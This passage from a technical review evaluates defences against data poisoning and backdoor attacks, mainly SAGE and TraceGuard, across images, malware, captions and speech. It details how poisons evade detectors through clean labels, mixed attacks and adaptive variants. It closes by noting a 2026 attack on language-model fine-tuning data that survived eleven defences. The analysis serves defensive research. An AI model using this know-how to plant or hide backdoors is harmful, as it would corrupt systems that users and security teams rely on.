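The other results are less dramatic than the paper's summary of them. Only I-BAU's set was less than 1% poisoned. Neural Cleanse's was 3% poisoned and MW-Net's was 20%, and even then MW-Net did better than no defence. Yet Zeng and colleagues write that all five defences deteriorate badly with less than 1% of the set poisoned, and Han and colleagues repeat this.

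None of these tests used clean-label poisons. MW-Net was tested on random label errors, and the other four on BadNets, which changes labels. The frequency detector uses only the image, so a correctly labelled poison with the same trigger would probably do as much damage as a mislabelled one. It is also more likely to end up in the clean set, because human inspectors usually miss it.

Han and colleagues leave this test of SAGE to future work, but the scoring rule shows roughly what to expect. Suppose that the trusted set has v verified poisons, and that h further poisons are hidden among its "clean" examples. SAGE is scoring another poison, which is equally similar to all of these, and the truly clean examples are so different that their weights are negligible. The score is then

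ĝ = v / (v + h)

With two verified poisons and one hidden one, the score is 0.67, and SAGE still flags the image. With two of each, the score would be 0.5, exactly at the threshold, but clean examples always have a little weight, which brings it just below, so SAGE keeps the poison.

Real poisons will be more similar to some poisons than to others. With one hidden poison and τ = 13.05, SAGE misses any poison whose similarity to the hidden one exceeds its similarity to the two verified ones by more than about 0.05. With two hidden poisons, about half of the poisons will be more similar to the hidden pair than to the verified pair, so recall should fall to about 50%.

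SAGE would also discard about half of the clean images in the base class, frogs, if both of the examples meant to be clean frogs were hidden poisons. All four frog examples would then be poisoned, two marked "poisoned" and two marked "clean", and SAGE would sort every frog image by which pair it resembles more.

The chance of such an error depends on how much of the base class the attacker has poisoned. The next table gives the chance that at least one of the two "clean" examples from the base class is really a poison. The second row assumes an expert who never mistakes a clean image for a poison.

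| Who verifies | CIFAR-10 (10% of the class poisoned) | Tiny ImageNet (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators like those in the inspection study | 18% | 74% |
| An expert who catches 90% of poisons | 2% | 17% |

Han and colleagues reply that an expert can certify a few dozen examples more reliably than hundreds or thousands. This is true, but each mistake matters more in a small set. One undetected poisoned image among 30 trusted frog images would hardly affect SAGE's scores, whereas one among two would be half of the program's examples of clean frogs.

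Zeng and colleagues propose using Meta-Sift to select the clean examples. That might work for CIFAR-10, but Meta-Sift failed when half of a class was poisoned, as in the Tiny ImageNet test. It would take less work to score each "clean" trusted example against the rest of the trusted set and have the expert look again at any with a high score. A hidden poison should be among them. Some clean frogs would be too, but checking two or three images again takes little time.

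The expert can also make the opposite mistake and count a clean image as a verified poison. Han and colleagues don't discuss this, though it is the more likely error for anyone who inspects images as poorly as the annotators did. If one of the two verified poisons is really a clean frog, SAGE should still find many poisons with the other, but it will also discard clean frogs that resemble the mistaken one. If both are clean, SAGE has no information about the attack.

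### Verified poisons that don't resemble the rest

According to Han and colleagues, the "central premise" of SAGE is that poisons lie in related regions of feature space. They acknowledge that an attacker could challenge this by making the poisons more varied, which would probably weaken the attack, but they don't test it.

The premise can also fail without any effort by the attacker if the data contain two unrelated attacks. Suppose both verified poisons are frogs, and a second attacker has altered pictures of trucks. A poisoned truck might have a similarity of 0.8 to the two trusted clean trucks and 0.2 to the poisoned frogs. At τ = 13.05, its score would be below 0.001, and SAGE would keep it because the expert has not verified any poisoned trucks.

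The defender needs at least one verified poison from each attack but doesn't know how many attacks there are. If two attacks contribute equally many poisons, two poisons found at random come from the same attack half the time. With four equal attacks, the defender must find 8.3 poisons on average to have one from each. At an overall poisoning rate of 1%, a perfect inspector would need about 830 inspections to find that many, compared with 200 to find the default two. Tracing doesn't avoid this problem, since each trace covers a single mistake.

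No test of SAGE has included two attacks at once. The best available evidence comes from tests of TraceGuard, a detector for image-text data that Li and colleagues published in September 2026. TraceGuard uses no trusted examples, so it can't fail for lack of a verified poison, but it still has to decide which examples belong together. Li and colleagues mixed up to four attacks in a dataset of 100,000 pairs with 600 poisons. The table shows the share of each attack's poisons that TraceGuard found.

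| Attacks in the data | Patch Backdoor | BadCLIP | ToxicTextCLIP | BadCLIP++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 100% | 99% | 91% | 100% |
| Two, in equal numbers | 5% | not included | not included | 100% |
| Four, in equal numbers | at least 90% | at least 90% | at least 90% | 1% |
| Four, in unequal numbers | at least 90% | at least 90% | at least 90% | 0% |

TraceGuard found every attack when each was used alone, but in each mixture of attacks it missed almost all the poisons from one attack, which varied with the mixture. Li and colleagues attribute this to the program's last step, which removes only one group of suspicious examples and so can miss poisons that follow another pattern. A second pass over the remaining data might catch those poisons, but would also discard more clean examples.

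The overall recall doesn't show that TraceGuard missed one of the attacks. It rose from 70% in the equal mixture of four attacks to 86% in the unequal one, largely because the missed attack had fewer poisons there.

SCR has a related weakness, since poisons in several classes could keep one another from standing out.

### Attackers who know the defence

Han and colleagues give two reasons why SAGE would be difficult to evade. The attacker doesn't have the weights of the feature extractor, so can't calculate the similarity SAGE will compute between two images. Even an attacker who had the weights wouldn't know which examples the expert will verify, because the expert chooses them after the attack.

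The extractor's weights are secret, but its training method and data are public. Anyone can train a similar network in half an hour, and attacks designed for one network often work on another. A defender could make the extractor harder to imitate by training it on private images.

The second reply doesn't help if the attacker can make all the poisons resemble ordinary frogs, because then it doesn't matter which ones the expert picks. It also assumes the trusted set is newer than the attack. A defender who reuses verified poisons to screen later data from the same supplier loses this advantage if the supplier learns which examples the defender rejected. Han and colleagues make no claim about an attacker who knows the trusted set, and they concede that neither reply stops an attacker from varying the poisons.

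One proposal is to measure how much effectiveness an attack loses as it becomes harder to detect. Li and colleagues made this kind of measurement for TraceGuard. They assumed an attacker who knew everything about the detector, adapted three attacks to evade it, and trained models on the data with and without filtering.

For two of the attacks, every adapted version that remained effective was still fully detectable. One adapted version of BadCLIP++ cut TraceGuard's recall from 100% to 1%, but the attack's success rate without any defence also fell from 87% to 8%.

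The third attack, Text-Guided Backdoor, shows that evading a detector doesn't always ruin the attack. TraceGuard's recall fell from 100% on the original attack to between 13% and 29% on the adapted versions. After filtering, the adapted versions succeeded 12% to 30% of the time, compared with under 2% for the original. These numbers are rough, because the original attack succeeded only 26% of the time without a defence and the results varied a lot between the three training runs.

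*Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports similar evidence for clean-label attacks on malware classifiers. A stealthier version of the attack got more poisoned examples past the defence's standard cut-off. But with 4% of the data poisoned and no defence, it succeeded 49% of the time, compared with 99% for the strongest versions. The researchers expect that attackers could also adapt to this particular defence by giving up some effectiveness, but they didn't test this.

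Yang and colleagues tested SCR on an attack designed to defeat it and on Adap-Blend, an older attack that allows comparison with other detectors. Adap-Blend is a version of Blended designed to make the poisons harder to separate from clean data in feature space. The table shows recall on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the training set poisoned for both attacks.

| Detector | Blended | Adap-Blend |
|---|---|---|
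| SCR | 100% | 98.6% |
| SPECTRE | 99.8% | 83.4% |
| Beatrix | 96.2% | 40.8% |
| FLARE | 97.8% | 1.0% |
| Confusion Training | 100% | 0% |

SPECTRE had an advantage because Yang and colleagues gave it the poisoned class and the number of poisons. SCR did best, although it flagged 3.6% of clean images, up from 1.1%. The results also depend on the dataset. On CIFAR-100, Confusion Training found 98.6% of the Adap-Blend poisons, but SPECTRE found only 17%.

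SCR's result is encouraging but limited, because both attacks change labels and Adap-Blend, which predates SCR, was designed to evade other detectors. The collapse of FLARE and Confusion Training is more informative, because it shows that a detector can score high against one attack and still fail against a variant designed to evade detection.

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work by Koh and others showed an attacker can beat data-poisoning defences on simple classification tasks. In their review of theoretical work, Severi and colleagues describe a result by Steinhardt and others that a defender who knows the true average of each class can filter out poisons very well, while one who has to estimate the averages from the poisoned data does so poorly. This favours having trusted examples, but two verified images per class give only a crude estimate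 of the true average.

Some defences have a mathematical guarantee that holds whatever the attacker knows. Deep Partition Aggregation splits the training data into many parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines their predictions by vote, so each poison can affect only one model. Severi and colleagues report that with 250 parts on CIFAR-10, it can guarantee its predictions for half of the dataset against nine added or deleted examples. The attacks in Han and colleagues' tests used 500 poisons, far more than that guarantee covers.

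### Malware and network traffic

Han and colleagues warn that SAGE may do worse on images unlike natural photographs, such as medical scans, because its extractor learned from the classes in CIFAR-100. They add that data other than images would need a separate evaluation. (The medical scans in Goel and colleagues' study tested what happens after some poisons have been identified, not how to find them.)

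Clean-label attacks are a natural threat to malware detection. A security company collects files from many sources and labels them itself, so an attacker can contribute harmless files but can't choose their labels. If some of those files carry a trigger, the model may classify malware as benign when it carries the same trigger.

Unlike a defender of CIFAR-10, a defender of a malware classifier knows the base class in advance, because there are only two classes and the attacker wants malware to pass as benign. But trusted examples are expensive. Severi and colleagues point out that checking a file or a record of network traffic for tampering can take complex analysis by a specialist, whereas companies can hire non-specialists to check images.

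Selective Amnesia, an existing defence, can fail when clean data is scarce. It retrains a backdoored model on wrong labels until the model forgets everything, then teaches it the original task again with clean data. In tests on network traffic, a clean set equal to 1% of the training data didn't stop the attack. With 5%, the attack's success rate fell from about 65% to 30%, and even 10% didn't eliminate the attack.

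Their own defence uses no trusted examples:

1. It picks the features that are most useful for classification, 4 of about 1,100 for network traffic and 16 of about 2,300 for files. An effective trigger usually has to involve such features.
2. It groups the benign examples into clusters by these features. Poisons with the same trigger tend to fall into the same few clusters.
3. It assumes that the largest cluster is clean, and trains a model on that cluster and all the malicious examples.
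4. It adds the clusters on which the model has the lowest loss, retrains, and repeats this until it has added 80% of the clusters.
5. It discards the rest.

On network traffic, this method cut the main attack's success rate from 51–88% to at most 6.5% for a classifier made of decision trees. On EMBER, a collection of Windows programs, the success rate fell from 25–99% to 6–21%. A different rule for choosing which clusters to discard lowered the maximum from 21% to 7%. The EMBER results are averages of only two runs per setting, on a tenth of the labelled files.

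Even a small loss of accuracy matters in malware detection, because a security product that blocks harmless files disrupts its customers' work. After the cleaning, which discarded suspicious examples, the malware classifier wrongly flagged about 2% of benign files. Overwriting the most important features of those examples instead reduced the figure to 1.65%, but left much more of the attack in place.

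These results support one assumption behind SAGE, that poisons with a shared trigger resemble each other, but they are weaker evidence that SAGE itself would work. SAGE would need a feature extractor for files or traffic, trained on a large labelled dataset that attackers haven't tampered with. Severi and colleagues also note that earlier attempts to run image detectors directly on malware features, instead of on a model's internal representation, were ineffective.

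### Speech, captions and text

In the speech experiment by Thebaud and colleagues, the attacker changed labels, so the results don't show how well a detector would find a correctly labelled recording with a faint added sound.

The most extensive evidence here for image-text pairs is a test of TraceGuard against 19 attacks. After filtering, 13 of the attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time, and 17 succeeded at most 10% of the time. Whether a label is correct is less clear-cut for captions than for class names, because a caption can be plausible without being complete. One of the 19 attacks, CBV, is explicitly clean-label. TraceGuard found 90% of CBV's poisons, but the attack succeeded only 4% of the time without filtering.

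High recall didn't always stop the attack. TraceGuard found 91% of the ToxicTextCLIP poisons, but the attack still succeeded 94% of the time. To find out why, Li and colleagues removed only the poisons that TraceGuard had detected and kept all the clean data. The attack then succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 1.6% when every poison was removed, so the few poisons that TraceGuard missed were enough to keep the attack working.

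TraceGuard also depends heavily on the pretrained network that supplies its features. Li and colleagues repeated all 19 tests with four other networks, using the same settings. Average recall, calculated from their results for each attack, was between 28% and 72% with these networks, compared with 98.4% with the original. The attacks that TraceGuard missed varied by network. With one of the four, it found all the BadCLIP++ poisons and none from another attack, and with a second, the results were almost exactly the reverse.

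SAGE may also be sensitive to the choice of extractor, though not necessarily to the same degree, because the two programs use features very differently.

The poisoning rate affects detection in ways that are hard to predict. When Li and colleagues varied the rate for BadCLIP++, TraceGuard discarded 10% of the data each time but found none of the poisons at the four rates tested between 0% and 5%. In the main experiment, it found all of them at a rate of about 0.3%, judging by how much data it removed. The poisoning rate alone can't explain this difference, so the size or make-up of the dataset must matter too.

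A defender may also suspect an attack when there is none. On datasets with no poisons, TraceGuard removed 5% to 10% of the examples when they came from a single source, and 20% when Li and colleagues mixed four sources. In the mixture, it removed 41% of the examples from one source and 6% from another, so filtering could change what a model learns about as well as how much data it has. SCR removed nothing in the equivalent test on images.

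Draganov and colleagues reported in February 2026 that their attack, which poisons text used to fine-tune language models, survived all 11 data-level defences they tested.
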